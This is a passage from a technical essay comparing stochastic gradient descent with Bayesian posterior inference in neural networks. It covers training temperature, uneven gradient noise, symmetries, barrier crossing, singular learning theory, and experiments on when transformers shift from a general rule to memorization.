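With α = 10^-4 and the same batch size, a weight with c = 1 would have a temperature of 1.25×10^-8, nearly 190,000 times the posterior's. With c = 10^-10, the temperature would be 1.25×10^-13, only about twice the posterior's. In a network with billions of weights, each may contribute very little to the gradient, so c could well be that small. Comparing α with 2.1×10^-6 therefore doesn't show which process is hotter.

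The temperature also varies between weights. If one weight has 100 times the gradient variance of another, its temperature is 100 times higher under plain SGD and 10 times higher under Adam. Mandt and colleagues showed that, among methods that rescale each weight separately, dividing each weight's learning rate by its gradient variance, instead of the square root of that variance, matches the posterior best. In their setting, rescaling with a full matrix would match the posterior exactly, but the number of entries in that matrix is the square of the number of weights, so it is too big to use for large networks.

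### Gradient noise is uneven

Mandt and colleagues derived their results by assuming that the noise follows a bell curve, that it is the same everywhere near the minimum, that the steps are small, and that the loss is a bowl that curves upward in every direction. These assumptions hold well on small problems such as linear regression, where the spread of SGD's weights closely matched the prediction. The bell-curve assumption is probably the safest of the four for large batches. When Smith and Le plotted the gradient of one weight over single images, the distribution had two peaks, but averages over 30 images looked close to a bell curve.

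The assumption that the loss is bowl-shaped is the least safe, because large networks have many directions in which the loss is flat. Even in a bowl, SGD's noise isn't uniform. If a model's probabilities are correct, the covariance of the per-token gradient equals the curvature of the loss, so the noise is stronger in directions where the loss curves more sharply.

Suppose that half the directions in a large network have curvature 1 and the other half 10^-6. The posterior is a thousand times wider in a shallow direction than in a steep one, and each direction adds an average of half a nat to the total loss, as in any ordinary minimum. SGD spreads equally far in both, because the weaker noise in a shallow direction exactly offsets the weaker pull back to the minimum. At the learning rate that Mandt and colleagues recommend, SGD's total excess loss also averages half a nat per weight, but each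 steep direction contributes one nat and each shallow one a millionth of a nat. SGD therefore matches the posterior's total excess loss while spreading too widely in the steep directions and far too narrowly in the shallow ones.

Unlike the posterior, SGD doesn't spread widely along shallow directions, so any tendency it has towards regions with many such directions must have a different cause.

Some training procedures produce more uniform noise. *A Function-Space Approach to the Statistical Mechanics of Learning Dynamics* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies noise in a network's outputs instead of its weights. Uniform noise comes from adding random perturbations to the outputs, or from labels so noisy that the label noise exceeds the network's own errors. Noise from ordinary batches is larger on examples the network gets wrong, and it can't push the outputs in every direction. In the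 paper's theory, training is biased towards functions that many weight settings implement, and this bias grows with the noise and disappears without it.

### Symmetries and flat regions

When the loss is exactly flat in some direction, the mismatch between SGD and the posterior becomes qualitative. *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Ziyin, Li and Ueda, 2025) studies networks whose output stays the same when some weights are multiplied by a factor and others are divided by it. Many networks have this symmetry, including those whose units are zero below a threshold and linear above it.

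The simplest case is a network that multiplies its input by two weights, u and w. Its output depends only on the product u × w, so all the settings with a given product lie on a curve of equal loss. Let G be the batch gradient with respect to the product. An SGD step changes u by −εwG and w by −εuG, and a little algebra gives

new (u² − w²) = old (u² − w²) × (1 − ε²G²)

Every batch with a nonzero G therefore brings u² and w² slightly closer together, and SGD eventually ends up where they are equal. Uniform noise would instead keep moving the weights along the curve indefinitely, which is correct because the likelihood is the same at every point on the curve.

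Ziyin and colleagues extended this to a model with several layers and many parallel chains of weights, and solved for SGD's long-run distribution. That distribution lies entirely on a thin set, like a line on a sheet of paper, to which the posterior gives zero probability. By the standard measure of distance between distributions, the two are infinitely far apart. They conclude that SGD may be a fundamentally inappropriate way to approximate the posterior for models with such symmetries.

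The solution assumes squared loss, a simplified linear network, and steps small enough to treat as continuous motion. It also describes the limit of endless training, which can be slow to approach. With batches of 1.6×10^7 tokens, a learning rate of 0.1 and a per-token variance of 1 in G, gradient noise would reduce the imbalance between u² and w² by only 0.06% over fifteen trillion tokens. Weight decay, a common setting that steadily shrinks all the weights, also reduces this imbalance and would probably do so faster.

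The infinite distance is also a smaller problem for claims about behavior than it seems. All the settings on one of these curves compute the same function, so a preference for the balanced point doesn't by itself favor one behavior over another. It does undermine counting settings, because the process ends at one point on each curve however many other points the curve has.

Corlouer and Macé (2024), in *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD*, looked at flat regions directly by running SGD on loss landscapes with one or two weights. They compared the results with the posterior, which settles on the flattest minimum (the one with the lowest λ) when several fit equally well. Their outcomes fall on both sides:

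- With one ordinary minimum and one flatter one, separated by a barrier, SGD escaped from the ordinary minimum to the flatter one at a steady rate, given a high enough learning rate.
- With two minima that were both flatter than a bowl, one more so than the other, SGD never left the less flat one during their runs.
- With a line of minima along the bottom of an ordinary valley, SGD zigzagged between the walls and worked its way to the flattest point on the line.
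- With a line of minima whose walls were themselves flatter than a bowl, SGD stopped wherever it first reached the line, even though no barrier lay between it and the flattest point.

They explain this by proving that, in their models, the noise covariance is proportional to the curvature near a minimum. Where the curvature is zero in every direction, there is no noise, and nothing moves the weights. In the ordinary valley, noise across the valley pushes the weights up the walls, where the slope has a component along the line.

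Redundant weights in a real network behave similarly. While a unit's outgoing weights are zero, its incoming weights receive zero gradient on every token. A Bayesian learner would be maximally uncertain about these incoming weights, but SGD leaves them at their starting values, apart from any weight decay.

These landscapes are very different from a language model's. Corlouer and Macé point out that their models are linear in the input, that their data are synthetic, and that developers don't usually train large models to a minimum. Still, a model with only two weights is enough to show that SGD and the posterior can favor different solutions when several are perfect.

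### A tempered posterior

*Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2025) gives a more favorable account. It models the late stage of training as diffusion through a porous material, like water seeping through soil. The pores are the regions of low loss, whose volume depends on λ. A second number, the spectral dimension, describes how quickly SGD spreads through the pores it can reach.

In ordinary diffusion, the distance from the starting point grows as the square root of time. Hennick and De Baerdemacker found slower growth in most of the trained networks they examined. For a language model with about a million parameters, trained on simple stories, the distance grew as time to the power 0.33, so doubling the training time increased it by 26% instead of 41%. For three image classifiers, the power was below 0.01, so they had practically stopped moving.

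They use this picture to derive the distribution that SGD settles into within a region. This distribution is proportional to exp(−L/T), where T depends on λ and on the spectral dimension. It is a tempered posterior, meaning the posterior with its likelihood raised to a power, which statisticians also use when their models are wrong. Because T reflects how easily SGD can move around in the region, SGD's solutions concentrate in accessible places more than the posterior's do. They suggest that this explains experiments in which SGD's solutions roughly matched those of a Bayesian sampler.

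They tested the claim on a toy problem with two interlocking crescents of points. They trained many identical small networks with SGD, approximated the posterior with a form of Langevin dynamics, and sorted the solutions into clusters. SGD's solutions fell in one cluster more often than the posterior's did. After they corrected for temperature, the two distributions almost coincided, with a divergence of 0.009.

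The derivation assumes large batches, a small learning rate, an existing steady state, and noise that a single number can describe. The last assumption conflicts with the evidence that noise follows the curvature. Hennick and De Baerdemacker defend it with a proof that the difference between the real noise and uniform noise becomes arbitrarily small as the learning rate falls or the batch grows. But the noise itself also vanishes in that limit, so the proof doesn't show that the noise is uniform relative to its own size. They also chose a length scale in the experiment to best fit SGD's distribution, which makes the agreement less impressive. Their theory doesn't explicitly cover Adam, which they say can have several spectral dimensions in one run.

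If they are right, SGD is Bayesian in form, but 1/T replaces the n in exp(−n × ΔL). The smallest loss difference that matters would then depend on the training settings and the local geometry. Their result also concerns a steady state within one region and doesn't establish how long SGD takes to move to another.

### Crossing a barrier

For two solutions separated by a barrier of higher loss, physicists and chemists have known the answer for uniform noise since the middle of the twentieth century. The Eyring–Kramers law combines Henry Eyring's theory of chemical reactions (1935) with Hendrik Kramers's model of a particle jostled over a hill (1940). Let h be the height of the barrier above the starting minimum. At low temperature, the average time that Langevin dynamics takes to cross is

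waiting time ≈ K × exp(h/T)

The factor K depends on the curvature of the loss at the minimum and at the saddle, the lowest point on the ridge between the two wells. The exponential reflects how rarely the process reaches the top of the barrier. In equilibrium, a setting at height h above the bottom of the well is less probable than one at the bottom by a factor of exp(−h/T).

The large n that makes the equilibrium odds decisive also prevents a sampler from reaching equilibrium. At the posterior's temperature, a barrier of a millionth of a nat per token gives a factor of exp(1.5×10^7), or about 10^6,500,000. A run with batches of 1.6×10^7 tokens has about 940,000 steps. If K is about one step, the highest barrier the run can be expected to cross is 14 times the temperature, or 9×10^-13 nats per token.

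Raising the temperature makes the barrier easier to cross, but it also weakens the preference for the better solution. Odds of 100 to 1 in favor of the better solution require a gap ΔL of at least 4.6 times the temperature. Crossing within 940,000 steps requires a barrier of at most 14 times the temperature. A temperature can meet both conditions only if the barrier is less than about three times the gap.

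Starting hot and cooling slowly doesn't avoid the problem. As the temperature falls, crossings become rarer, and they effectively stop when the waiting time exceeds the length of the run. The odds at that moment are then frozen in. For two wells of the same shape, with h measured from the worse one, this gives

final odds ≈ (number of steps)^(ΔL/h)

For a gap of 10^-9 and a barrier of 10^-6, the odds are 1.014 to 1, and doubling the number of steps hardly changes them. The posterior odds are 10^6,514 to 1. The 1.014 figure is a rough estimate that ignores K, which can be very large or very small in a network with billions of weights. Still, it shows that the equilibrium odds may have little bearing on the outcome when the barrier is much higher than the gap.

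SGD's uneven noise changes these figures, possibly in SGD's favor. Because the noise is stronger in steep directions, SGD can leave a sharp minimum much sooner than it could with uniform noise of the same average strength. In Corlouer and Macé's experiments, the sharpness of the starting minimum and the learning rate affected the escape rate more than the barrier's height did. Making the minimum sharper also raised the barrier, yet the weights escaped more easily. However, escape driven by sharpness selects against sharp minima, which don't necessarily have higher loss.

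### How λ enters the waiting time

The classical law assumes that the starting minimum is an ordinary bowl. Wang and Zhu (2026), in *An Eyring-Kramers Formula for Singular Wells*, extended it to the flat and branching minima that singular learning theory describes, answering a question from the collection of open problems that accompanies Levine's survey. For a network with d weights and a starting well with learning coefficient λ, the logarithm of the average waiting time is

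h/T + (d/2 − λ) × log(1/T)

plus a smaller logarithmic term and a constant. In an ordinary bowl λ = d/2, so the second term vanishes and the classical law returns. In a flatter well it is positive, and the process takes longer to leave. At the posterior's temperature, each unit by which λ is lower multiplies the waiting time by 1.5×10^13. This is the same factor by which it raises the well's posterior probability, since a well that is harder to leave holds the process for more of the time.

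In a network with 8 billion weights, a well with λ of 2 billion instead of the maximum of 4 billion would add 61 billion nats to the logarithm, as much as raising the barrier by 0.004 nats per token. Taken at face value, this means that a Langevin process would almost never leave a simple solution once it had found one.

That figure probably exaggerates the effect in a real network, because the formula assumes a single saddle with nonzero curvature in every direction. This assumption makes the exit extremely narrow compared with the well. Redundant weights that make a minimum flat may well flatten the saddle too, which would widen the exit. Wang and Zhu leave flat saddles to future work.

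They also assume uniform noise, an analytic loss, and weights that wrap around like angles, which keeps the process from diverging. Their two wells fit the data equally well, so the theorem doesn't cover the case where one solution is slightly better than the other. It gives the average waiting time for a crossing in the low-temperature limit, and Wang and Zhu note that finding the chance of a crossing within a fixed training run would require more information. Applying the result to a network's behavior would also require showing that the two wells implement different functions, since separate wells can implement the same one.

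### Moving without a barrier

A large network's best settings may form a connected set, with no barrier between solutions. Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, finds that Langevin dynamics at very low temperature drifts along such a set towards parts with lower λ and tends to get trapped there.

The loss x⁴y², from a family that Larsson uses as an illustration, shows why. This loss is zero along both axes. A process that starts on the x-axis jitters slightly in the y direction, within a valley whose width is proportional to 1/x². The valley's widening near the origin acts like a force of 2/x towards the origin, which becomes stronger as the process approaches. Once the process arrives, it continues along the y-axis and never returns to the x-axis. The value of λ is 1/2 on the x-axis and 1/4 on the y-axis.

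This movement takes far less time than crossing a barrier, because the time grows in proportion to 1/T rather than exponentially with 1/T. It is still very slow at T = 1/n. With c = 1 and the learning rate that matches the posterior, uniform noise would move each weight by about 5×10^-7 over one pass through fifteen trillion tokens. A learning rate of 0.1 would move each weight by about 0.02, which could matter, but the temperature would then be so high that a loss gap of 10^-9 would hardly affect the odds.

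Larsson assumes uniform noise and an analytic loss. He identifies what the limiting motion should be on each part of the set, but he doesn't prove that the process converges to it or join the parts into a single motion. He also holds the dataset fixed and lets the learning rate shrink, whereas singular learning theory lets the dataset grow, and he leaves the connection between the two limits as an open problem. His result seems to conflict with Corlouer and Macé's last landscape, in which SGD stopped on a line of minima instead of drifting to the flattest point. The results differ because uniform noise keeps moving the parameters where the landscape is flat, while batch noise fades away there.

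Levine lists the link between Watanabe's theorem and gradient descent among his open problems for mathematicians, under the name "Opposing staircases". The problem concerns deep linear networks, whose layers only multiply by matrices. These networks are a natural place to start because λ is known for them and their training is simple enough to follow by hand.

A network that learns a single number σ as the product of two weights shows why the Bayesian and gradient-descent accounts of learning could differ. With squared loss and both weights equal at the start, the product s changes under gradient descent at the rate 2s(σ − s). If s starts at a small value s₀, it reaches half of σ after a time of about log(σ/s₀)/(2σ), where time is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. For s₀ = 10^-6, this time is about 58 for σ = 0.1 and 460 for σ = 0.01.

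In a larger linear network, a Bayesian learner with unit noise in the data includes a component of strength σ once n × σ²/2 exceeds Δλ × log n. With Δλ = 1, this takes about 1,500 data points for σ = 0.1 and 250,000 for σ = 0.01. Gradient descent also learns the stronger component first, but when it learns each one depends on the length of training rather than the amount of data. A run that ends at time 200 will have learned the σ = 0.1 component and almost none of the σ = 0.01 component, even if the dataset contains fifteen trillion examples.

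## Experiments comparing trained networks with Bayesian predictions

In small networks, researchers can estimate which solutions SGD finds and which have the highest posterior probability, and compare them. The two agree closely in some experiments, but in others the posterior switches to a better solution and SGD never does.

### Functions that already fit the data

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) made an early large-scale comparison in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*. They used yes-or-no classification of images, movie reviews and other data, and defined a function as the list of labels a network gives to a fixed set of test examples. To estimate the probability that SGD finds a given function, they trained between 10,000 and a million copies of a network from random starting weights. They stopped training each copy as soon as it classified every training example correctly, then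 counted how often each list of test labels came up.

The corresponding posterior probability is the chance that random weights produce the function, given that they classify every training example correctly. Drawing random weights until some fit would take far too long, so Mingard and colleagues used Gaussian processes, which exactly describe infinitely wide networks with random weights and approximate wide finite ones well.

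The two sets of probabilities agreed closely for three types of network and for several variants of SGD, including Adam. Among functions that fit the training data, posterior probabilities spanned hundreds of orders of magnitude. The most probable functions were simple and made few errors on the test examples, and SGD found these most often. Changing the optimizer or the batch size made small but measurable differences. The authors concluded that networks favor simple functions mainly because so many weight settings implement them, and that SGD adds little to this preference. This is a reason to be cautious about generalizing from Corlouer and Macé's landscapes with one or two weights, where SGD and the posterior favored different perfect solutions.

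The result has little bearing on small loss gaps, because the comparison covers only functions with no training errors. In the paper's setup, a function has a likelihood of 1 if it gets every training label right and 0 otherwise. The remaining functions all have the same likelihood, so the factor exp(−n × ΔL) doesn't affect their relative probabilities. The experiment tests whether SGD finds these functions in line with their prior probabilities, but it can't show how much extra loss a larger volume of weight settings can offset under SGD.

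The number of runs also limits the odds that the experiment can check. A function that SGD finds less than once in a million runs will probably not appear, so the comparison can confirm odds of up to about a million to one. Bayes' rule gives far higher odds for a loss gap of a billionth of a nat.

### A transition that SGD misses

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) studies solutions that differ in both loss and complexity. Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions. The network is trained to compress six numbers, only one of which is nonzero at a time, into two numbers and then reconstruct the original six. It represents inputs as directions in a plane, and in the main solutions these directions point to the corners of a regular polygon. The pentagon solution represents only five of the six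 inputs, while the hexagon solution represents all six.

The pentagon has a loss of 0.0687 and a learning coefficient λ of 7. The hexagon has a loss of 0.0482 and a λ of 8.5. With a constant added for the prior, the free-energy crossover formula predicts that the posterior will switch from the pentagon to the hexagon at 601 data points. Chen and colleagues sampled the posterior at different dataset sizes and found the switch between 600 and 700. Without the constant, the formula would predict a switch at about 445, so even in a network with 18 parameters, a term that most discussions drop raises the predicted crossover by about a third.

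Chen and colleagues also trained the network with SGD on 1,000 data points, at which the formula favors the hexagon by about 1,700 to 1. The weights paused at one polygon after another, and each move lowered the loss and raised the estimated λ. Some runs reached the pentagon, but none were seen to move from there to the hexagon, although a typical run lasted 225,000 steps. They suggest that this move is possible but unlikely at each step, as one would expect if a high barrier separated the two solutions. SGD did not close this loss gap of 0.02 per data point, which is about 20 million times as large as a gap of one billionth.

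From these results, they proposed the "Bayesian antecedent hypothesis" that whenever SGD moves from one solution to another, the posterior also shifts from the first to the second at some dataset size. The reverse need not hold. Their calculations supported the hypothesis for most of the moves they saw and were inconclusive for two. The hypothesis gives no way to convert training steps into data points. SGD cycled through the same 1,000 points in each run, so the dataset size stayed fixed while the network moved between solutions.

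### From a general rule to memorization

In pretraining, nearly every batch is new text, so the number of data points grows with the number of steps. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues reproduced this condition with transformers, the type of network used in most language models, in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025).

Each training sequence has a task, a hidden list of eight numbers, and consists of 16 pairs (x, y). Each x is a random list of eight numbers, and y is the sum of those numbers, each multiplied by the matching number in the task, plus some noise. The network has to predict each y from its x and the earlier pairs. The tasks come from a fixed pool, and Carroll and colleagues varied its size from one task to 32,768.

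Two strategies do well. One is ridge regression, a general rule that estimates the task from the pairs alone and works for any task. The other memorizes the whole pool and averages the stored tasks, giving more weight to those that better explain the pairs so far. For any finite pool, memorizing has the lower loss on training sequences, but it does badly on new tasks. Enlarging the pool makes the memorizing strategy more complex and reduces its advantage in loss.

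The crossover formula therefore suggests that a network will memorize a small pool without first learning the general rule. With a medium pool it should learn the general rule and memorize later, and with a large pool it should keep the general rule for a very long time. Transformers with 2.65 million parameters followed this pattern. For pools of 16 to 128 tasks, the loss on new tasks fell toward that of ridge regression, then rose as the networks memorized. It began to rise after 2,570 steps with 16 tasks and after 14,700 with 128. Estimates of λ for the memorizing networks increased with pool size and passed the value for ridge regression at about the size where the two-stage pattern began. The estimates stopped increasing above 32 tasks, perhaps because the networks memorized only approximately.

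The agreement is qualitative, since Carroll and colleagues didn't calculate when each crossover should occur. It also fails for large pools. With 362 or more tasks, the transformers learned ridge regression and kept to it until training ended at 150,000 steps, whereas a Bayesian learner would eventually memorize any finite pool that the network could represent. Carroll and colleagues consider several explanations without reaching a firm conclusion: the network may be too small, training may be too short, networks may become less able to change as training goes on, or SGD may not behave like the posterior.

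A rough calculation suggests that a Bayesian learner would have had far more data than it needed to favor memorizing. With 362 tasks, a learner that knows the pool loses at most log 362, or 5.9 nats, per sequence because it doesn't know which task applies. A learner that knows only the bell curve the tasks came from loses about 18 nats. Memorizing therefore gains about 12 nats per sequence. Even if it also raised λ by 1.3 million, the most that a network of this size allows, the formula would favor memorizing after about two million sequences, or 2,000 steps.

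The transformers saw 154 million sequences. Even the networks trained on 128 tasks, which did memorize, shifted toward memorization much later than this calculation predicts. Either the networks could not easily represent the memorizing strategy, or the terms missing from the formula are very large, or SGD used its data much less efficiently than Bayes' rule would.

### A fitted formula for the odds

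*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) builds such inefficiency into a formula for the posterior odds and fits the formula to training runs. In-context learning means picking up a task from examples in the input, as in the regression experiments. The researchers trained small transformers in three settings, each with a pool of D tasks, where D ranged from 4 to 4,096.

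| Setting | What the network predicts | General rule | Memorizing strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balls and urns | The next ball drawn from an urn | Count each type of ball so far and add one to each count | Average the stored urns, weighted by how well each explains the balls so far |
| Linear regression | The next y, given its x | Ridge regression on the earlier pairs | Average the stored tasks, weighted by how well each explains the pairs |
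| Classification | The label of a noisy copy of an earlier item | Use the labels of similar items in the sequence | Use the stored labels of similar items and ignore the sequence |

Their formula gives the log-odds of the memorizing strategy against the general rule:

log-odds = γ × N^(1−α) × ΔL − ΔK^β

Its symbols have the following meanings:

- N is the number of training updates, each on a batch of newly generated sequences.
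- ΔL is the general rule's average loss on the training tasks minus the memorizing strategy's.
- K is the length of a strategy in bits. To estimate it, Wurgaft and colleagues compressed the strategy's code and stored data with four standard programs and took the smallest result.
- ΔK^β is shorthand for log 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β), where K_M and K_G are the lengths of the memorizing strategy and the general rule. The exponent β sets how steeply the penalty rises with length.
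- α determines how quickly additional updates lose value as evidence. At α = 0 they all count equally.
- γ converts updates into units of evidence, and so depends on batch size and sequence length.

With α = 0, β = 1 and γ equal to the number of data points per update, this is ordinary Bayesian updating with the Solomonoff predictor's prior of 2^−K. The log-odds correspond to a probability p for memorizing, and the formula predicts that the network's output will be p times the memorizing strategy's prediction plus (1 − p) times the general rule's.

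The exponent 1 − α comes from the power laws that describe how loss falls during training. If the loss after n updates is A/n^α above its floor, the excess summed over N updates grows in proportion to N^(1−α). Wurgaft and colleagues divide this sum by the loss they assume an ideal Bayesian learner would remove in one update, and treat the result as the effective number of updates.

This step is closer to an assumption than a derivation, because a power law in the loss doesn't imply that evidence grows sublinearly. A Bayesian learner that picks up a long list of regularities, like the one in the discussion of free energy, also has a power-law loss curve, yet its evidence grows in proportion to n. So the support for the exponent has to come from how well the formula fits.

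The formula fits the networks' predictions very well. Wurgaft and colleagues chose its three free parameters, α, β and γ, to match the predictions on 80% of the combinations of N and D, and kept the rest for testing. They used the same three values across a group of 11 training runs, and repeated the procedure for 72 such groups, varying network width, sequence length and the number of dimensions. The mean R² was 0.97 in linear regression, where 1 would be a perfect fit. In balls and urns, the mean rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs was 0.97, and in classification the mean agreement was 0.92. The formula's probability for memorizing also correlated at 0.98 or 0.99 with a separate measure, not used in the fit, of how close each network was to memorizing.

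All three parameters were necessary. Without α, the formula predicts that networks memorize much too quickly, and without β it penalizes complexity too heavily. Wider networks had a lower β, so their complexity penalty was weaker and they memorized more. Wurgaft and colleagues don't state the values they fitted for α, although α largely determines how much a tiny loss gap can matter.

The formula fit three sets of classification runs only after the estimated length of the general rule's code was multiplied by five. With a constant learning rate, many networks also stopped partway to memorization, although the formula predicts that they would continue. This is roughly what one would expect if SGD has a fixed temperature, which caps the odds. Lowering the learning rate during training brought some runs closer to the formula, but not reliably. In linear regression, it worked after 500 warm-up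 steps but failed after 5,000.

For balls and urns, Wurgaft and colleagues also ran much longer experiments, with up to 2 million updates for 256 urns and 10 million for 512. These networks passed the halfway point to memorization, but later than the formula predicted, which suggests that evidence may grow even more slowly than N^(1−α) late in training. Too little training may therefore also explain why Carroll and colleagues' transformers never memorized the larger pools, though the task and learning-rate schedule differed.

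### What sublinear evidence does to a tiny gap

If evidence grows sublinearly, trillions of tokens count for much less than in the Bayesian calculation. An illustrative value for α is 0.3, which is close to the exponent of about 1/3 in the power laws for language-model loss. If each token counts as one update and γ = 1, then 1.5×10^13 tokens have the effect of (1.5×10^13)^0.7, or about 1.7×10^9. A gap of 10^-9 nats then gives 1.7 nats of evidence (odds of about 5 to 1) instead of 15,000 nats (odds of 10^6,514 to 1). The gap needed to shift the odds by a factor of e rises from 6.7×10^-14 to 6×10^-10 nats.

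In the formula, however, N counts updates, and each update in the K2-Horizon run covered 33.6 million tokens. Setting γ to the number of tokens per update counts every token in the first update fully as evidence. With α = 0.3, the run's 450,000 updates then equal about 3×10^11 effective tokens, and the same gap gives 300 nats.

| α | Effective tokens, one token per update | Evidence from a gap of 10^-9 (nats) | Effective tokens, one batch per update | Evidence from a gap of 10^-9 (nats) |
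|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5×10^13 | 15,000 | 1.5×10^13 | 15,000 |
| 0.1 | 7.2×10^11 | 720 | 4.1×10^12 | 4,100 |
| 0.3 | 1.7×10^9 | 1.7 | 3.0×10^11 | 300 |
| 0.5 | 3.9×10^6 | 0.004 | 2.3×10^10 | 23 |

The choice of unit matters as much as the exponent. At α = 0.3, a loss difference of a billionth of a nat is weak evidence if each update is a single token, but overwhelming evidence if each update is a batch.

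The complexity penalty can shrink too. Suppose the better of two strategies takes a million bits to write down and the worse one takes 10,000. With ordinary Bayesian evidence and β = 1, the better strategy needs an advantage of about 4.6×10^-8 nats per token. At β = 0.5, the penalty falls from 686,000 nats to 624. With the effective count of 1.7×10^9 tokens, the required advantage is then 3.7×10^-7 nats per token, which is only eight times higher even though the effective amount of data is 9,000 times smaller. Sublinear evidence therefore protects a slightly worse solution most when the rival is about equally complex.

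Nobody has tested the formula on language models, so their values of α and γ are unknown. The formula also covers only two strategies, which the researchers could write down in advance, whereas a language model could learn any of a vast number of strategies that no one has listed.

### Memorization in stages

*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (Turnbull and Simon, 2026) reproduces the move from a general rule to memorization without competition between two strategies. It uses kernel regression, which predicts from a fixed measure of similarity between inputs and can't develop new internal features. An existing theory describes the order in which kernel regression learns the parts of its target. In the regression task, the target is the memorizing strategy, because it has the lowest loss on the training tasks. Turnbull and Simon broke this strategy down into polynomials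 and found that kernel regression learns the low-degree ones first.

With little data, the method learns the degree-one part and predicts from the average of the training tasks. It next learns the degree-three part, which multiplies each earlier x by its y and uses the sum of the results as an estimate of the task. This comes close to ridge regression and works on new tasks. In a problem with seven pairs in five dimensions, reaching this stage takes around 600 samples. The higher-degree parts depend on finer statistics of the training pool, such as its skewness (how lopsided it is) and kurtosis (how heavy its tails are). They pull each estimate toward the nearest stored task, and performance on new tasks gets worse.

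The general rule is therefore incomplete memorization. Ridge regression is the best strategy for tasks drawn from a Gaussian distribution, which is fully described by its mean and covariance. A learner that has picked up only those two statistics of its training pool behaves as if the tasks were Gaussian, so it handles new tasks well. Large pools delay memorization because a larger random sample looks more Gaussian, which leaves less for the higher-degree parts to learn.

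This account requires no curve fitting, and its predictions for kernel regression matched experiments with up to 50,000 samples. Turnbull and Simon then tested it on 12-layer transformers trained with Adam. They gave every network a pool of 256 tasks but adjusted the pools to differ mainly in kurtosis. Networks with an ordinary random pool learned the general rule and then began to memorize. Reducing the kurtosis to 30% of its usual value delayed memorization, and with no kurtosis the network kept using the general rule throughout training.

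The paper makes only cautious claims about how far this extends. Its theory covers linear regression with normally distributed inputs, and it doesn't show that the general rule is a truncated form of memorization in other tasks, let alone in natural language.

### Telling the accounts apart

The kurtosis experiment is hard to reconcile with Wurgaft and colleagues' formula. The pools all contain 256 tasks, so the memorizing strategy should compress to about the same size for each. The pools with reduced kurtosis are also symmetric, which if anything should make them easier to compress. Turnbull and Simon checked that small differences between the memorizing strategies' errors on new tasks don't explain the delay. If ΔL on the training tasks is also similar, the formula predicts that memorization starts at about the same time for every pool.

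A defender of the free-energy account could reply that compressed size is a poor measure of how complex a strategy is for a transformer to implement, a problem that Wurgaft and colleagues list as a crucial limitation. Perhaps memorizing a pool with no kurtosis requires a solution with a much higher λ. Researchers could check this by estimating λ for networks that have memorized each kind of pool, but they would first have to get a network to memorize the pool without kurtosis.

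Turnbull and Simon trained a network with fixed random features on a pool of only four tasks in three dimensions, chosen so that their mean was zero and their spread was equal in every direction. The network learned the general rule and hadn't memorized the tasks after a billion samples. Four tasks take very few bits to store, so a penalty on description length gives a learner almost no reason to delay memorizing them. If a transformer trained on the same tasks memorized them right away, that would favor the account based on description length, while a long period of following the general rule would favor learning in stages.

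The two accounts also differ on what a network does halfway through the transition. In Wurgaft and colleagues' formula, it mixes the two complete strategies in the same proportion for every input. If it learns in stages, it should have fully learned some parts of the memorizing strategy and not begun others. One could subtract the best-fitting mixture from the network's predictions and check whether the remainder has the shape of the missing polynomials. The high R² means that any remainder is small, but it could still have a recognizable pattern.

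None of this is evidence against Bayesian learning in general, because the learner in Turnbull and Simon's theory is itself Bayesian. Kernel regression with a ridge penalty gives exactly the average prediction of a Gaussian-process posterior, which Mingard and colleagues also used. This learner spreads its probability over a continuous range of functions instead of two strategies. Evidence about each part of the target accumulates in proportion to n, and the parts become detectable one after another. Summarizing that process as a contest between two strategies might well make progress toward memorization look sublinear. In that case α would partly reflect the two-strategy summary, and tiny gaps would matter more than the table suggests.

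The most useful experiment for the argument from tiny gaps would change only the loss gap. In the existing experiments, the gap changes together with the size or shape of the pool. One could instead dilute the training data with sequences on which both strategies make identical predictions. If nine in ten sequences were of this kind, ΔL would fall to a tenth without either strategy becoming more complex. A learner whose evidence grows in proportion to the data should then take about ten times as many updates to begin memorizing. With α = 0.3, Wurgaft and colleagues' formula implies about 27 times as many. If SGD instead has a fixed temperature, the diluted gap might no longer outweigh the difference in complexity, and the network would then keep the general rule however long it trained.

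## How small a difference pretraining picks up

The loss gaps in these experiments were large. The two polygons differed by 0.02 nats per data point, and memorizing a pool of tasks saved about 12 nats per sequence. Directly testing a gap of 10^-9 nats per token in a language model would be very hard, because confirming that the gap exists takes around 10^14 tokens when the two models' predictions typically differ by 1%. The evidence at pretraining scale is therefore indirect. Most of it comes from repeated training runs, which show how much the final loss varies by chance, and from rare documents, which show how little data it takes to change a model.

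### One pass through the data

The posterior depends on the loss of every candidate setting over all n tokens, a total that SGD never computes. In the K2-Horizon run, the network processed each of the 450,000 batches once, and its weights changed before the next batch. On one batch of 33.6 million tokens, a gap of 10^-9 nats per token adds up to 0.03 nats. If the two hypotheses' predictions differ by about 1% per token, chance moves the batch total by about 58 nats in either direction, so a single step contains almost no information about which hypothesis is better.

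The information can still build up in the weights. As long as the weights stay in roughly the same place, the gradients from thousands of batches add up to the gradient on all the batches together. Once the weights have moved a long way, the earlier gradients were computed at weights the network no longer has. How well SGD accumulates small differences therefore depends on the path the weights take during training.

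Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Implicit Bias*, studied that path by training the small version of the language model GPT-2 on web text with different batch sizes. When the network went through a limited dataset many times, the small-batch runs, which are noisier, eventually reached a lower loss on new text. In a single pass, the large-batch runs did better after any given number of steps. Vyas and colleagues then raised the batch size of a noisy run from 64 to 512 partway through. Its loss dropped sharply, then followed the curve of a run that had used large batches from the start, shifted in time. After the change, its predictions differed from those of a low-noise model with the same loss only about as much as the predictions of two low-noise models with different starting weights differ from each other.

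The authors call this the "golden path" hypothesis: in single-pass training, SGD follows the route noiseless gradient descent would take, and the noise only makes it wobble around that route. They prove a version for bowl-shaped losses with uniform noise, where the average position of the noisy runs exactly matches that of the noiseless run at every step. They acknowledge that the hypothesis fails in some simple examples.

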